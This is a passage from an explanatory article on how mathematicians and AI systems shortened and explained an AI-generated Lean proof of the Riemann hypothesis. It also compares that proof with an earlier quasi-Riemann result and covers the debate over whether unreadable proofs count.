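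At ten seconds a line, a person could read the shorter version in 26 working days. This is a strong reason not to judge how complicated a solution is from the first version a machine produces. The shortening was safe because Lean could check every new version as strictly as the original.

Sernau's team also published a version for human readers, with more documentation and a clearer structure. It has about 300,000 lines, four times as many as the shortest version. Explaining something often means repeating things, naming intermediate ideas and saying what a step is for, which adds length. This case doesn't fit the argument at the start of this section, which relies on a short description being nearly the same as a usable one.

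The blog Computational Complexity (2026) mentions a measure called the de Bruijn factor, which is the length of a formal proof divided by the length of the human one. The mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki prepared a 1,155-page account of the Riemann proof in ordinary mathematical language. At 40 lines a page, that is about 46,000 lines, which gives a factor of roughly 380 for the original code and 1.6 for the compact version. The comparison is crude because a line of Lean and a line of prose can contain very different amounts of mathematics, but it suggests that most of the original length came from how Claude wrote the proof.

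### What people have understood so far

The announcement quoted by thezvi in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* says Alpöge expected the proof to be "massively simplified". It describes the argument as derived from a method by Sergei Stepanov, which works for a simpler, related hypothesis. Stepanov's method relies on functions that are zero many times over at the same point. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent, and Claude's contribution included a way to imitate this repetition with a very long chain of operations from another part of number theory.

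Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo began writing a guide with help from several AI systems. Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann* reports that the second version, two days after the announcement, had 265 pages, and that a central step still depended on 13 statements the guide didn't prove. By the start of December, Rubinstein had explained the basic argument in 15 steps, according to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*.

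One of its main ideas is to construct objects that are highly divisible and then show that they can't be large. A simple case shows why these properties conflict. A whole number divisible by 1,000 is either zero or at least 1,000 in size, so if a separate argument shows that its size is below 1,000, it must be zero. The proof uses a far more elaborate version of this conflict to control the primes. A reader can understand this much in a minute, but it leaves out the difficult part, which is how to construct the objects.

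Other groups have produced complete accounts. Besides Naskręcki's, there is one of 1,687 pages and an article by a team in Zagreb under Siniša Slijepčević. The team used its own AI system to turn the code into prose within days, according to srednja.hr's *Velik uspjeh profesora PMF-a*. Slijepčević considers the clearer logical structure more important than the translation into words. But AI wrote much of the long expositions, and at the start of December nobody had completed a full independent review of them. As with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper, the Lean proof doesn't guarantee that the prose is right.

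The missing part is what Tao calls a "penumbra", the additional insight that people normally gain while working on a proof. A mathematician who spends years on a problem learns which approaches fail and which steps matter, and some of this appears in the paper. Tao divides mathematical work into five stages: finding a proof, checking it, explaining it, having other mathematicians digest it, and incorporating it into the general theory and teaching. AI and Lean have greatly accelerated the first two, but in Tao's view they can't complete the other three by themselves.

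### Half a page

A weaker result from October shows how short an explanation can become once somebody understands the proof. OpenAI's model had proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which rules out zeros in a strip of fixed width instead of putting them all on one line. Infobae's *¿El mayor logro de la IA en matemática?* (2026), drawing on reporting by Quanta Magazine, describes a 199-page version showing that no zero has a real part above 7/8 and a 49-page version proving the same for 11/12.

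The difference affects how accurate the formula for counting primes is guaranteed to be. For primes up to $10^{120}$, and ignoring smaller factors, the full Riemann hypothesis limits the error to about $10^{60}$, the 199-page version to $10^{105}$ and the 49-page version to $10^{110}$. Specialists mostly studied the 49-page version, the weakest of the three, because it was the shortest. Lean had checked the main result of the long version but not that of the short one, so in October neither had passed both specialist and machine review.

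Radziwiłł said that the argument of the 49-page paper could fit in half a page. Other mathematicians had privately written versions of 7 to 13 pages. Nobody could check the result from a half-page outline alone, but a specialist could reconstruct much of the proof from it.

It can be so short because of what its readers already know. Alexander Dunn, another number theorist, described the proof as a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas, and a formula that he and Radziwiłł proved in 2021 is one of its main ingredients. Radziwiłł can refer to that formula in a few words, while a student would first have to read the paper about it. The length of a solution's shortest explanation therefore depends on the listener. In chess, too, "smothered mate" is enough for an experienced player, but a beginner needs the whole line.

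The original papers were also badly written. Radziwiłł called them horrible and thought any journal would have rejected them at once. Most of the difficulty in this case came from the presentation. The model's main contribution seems to have been trying a combination of familiar tools that experts had expected to be too weak.

### Poor exposition or true complexity

Litt distinguished these possibilities before the Riemann proof appeared, in the interviews that HeadTopics summarises. People might fail to understand an AI's proof because it is badly explained, or because it is so complicated that nobody could read it in a lifetime. If the explanation is bad, many mathematicians will work on improving it, and AI can help them. If the proof is too complicated, Litt thought it would make people more confident in something they already believed but change little about their working lives.

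The quasi-Riemann proof clearly belongs with the badly explained ones. The full proof at first looked truly complex, but it shrank by more than 99% in five days. It may still be much harder than its predecessor. Jonathan Keating of the University of Oxford, quoted in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, found mostly familiar ideas in the October result but thought the new proof looked completely different. Filippo Nuccio, another mathematician, said it seemed to contain practically all the number theory of the last 50 years. A half-page explanation is therefore unlikely soon.

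A proof by a person might also be long. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil released a 940-page manuscript by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI, that aims to prove a general form of the hypothesis. The manuscript has known flaws, and an earlier attempt by Masullo failed. If it can be repaired, its length would suggest that the problem requires a long argument, at least with present methods.

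Mathematicians disagree about the value of a proof while nobody can read it. Jordan Ellenberg of the University of Wisconsin–Madison said he would not count an unreadable Lean proof of 20 billion tokens as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Leo de Moura, who created Lean, considered a well-checked proof a major achievement even if nobody understood it at first, and expected researchers to make progress by taking it apart. They partly mean different things by "proof", since de Moura means a justification and Ellenberg wants to learn something from it. The events of November support de Moura's prediction, because people did take the proof apart and begin to understand it.

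Adam Brown, a physicist at Google DeepMind, expects AI to become better than people at both finding and explaining proofs. Brown has found language models to be patient teachers of subjects outside Brown's expertise, and thinks they could teach new mathematics too. Some mathematicians already use models this way. Bryce Kerr of the University of New South Wales first asks a model for the new ideas and overall plan of an AI's paper, then tries to fill in the details independently.

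The work on the Riemann proof partly supports Brown, since AI wrote the compact version, its documentation and much of the prose. However, progress may be slower on explanation than on proof, because explanations have no automatic checker equivalent to Lean. A model can practise shortening a proof millions of times while a checker rejects its mistakes, but testing an explanation requires somebody to read it and then try to use the idea on a new problem.

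One such problem already has a provisional solution. On 29 November the company Axiom Math announced that it had extended the method to a wider family of zeta functions. An independent check confirmed that the Lean code compiles and assumes exactly three outside results, as the company had stated, but nobody has yet confirmed that these match the published theorems. The extension shows that the method is useful beyond the original problem. It is much weaker evidence that people have learned to use the method, because Axiom also builds AI systems for mathematics.
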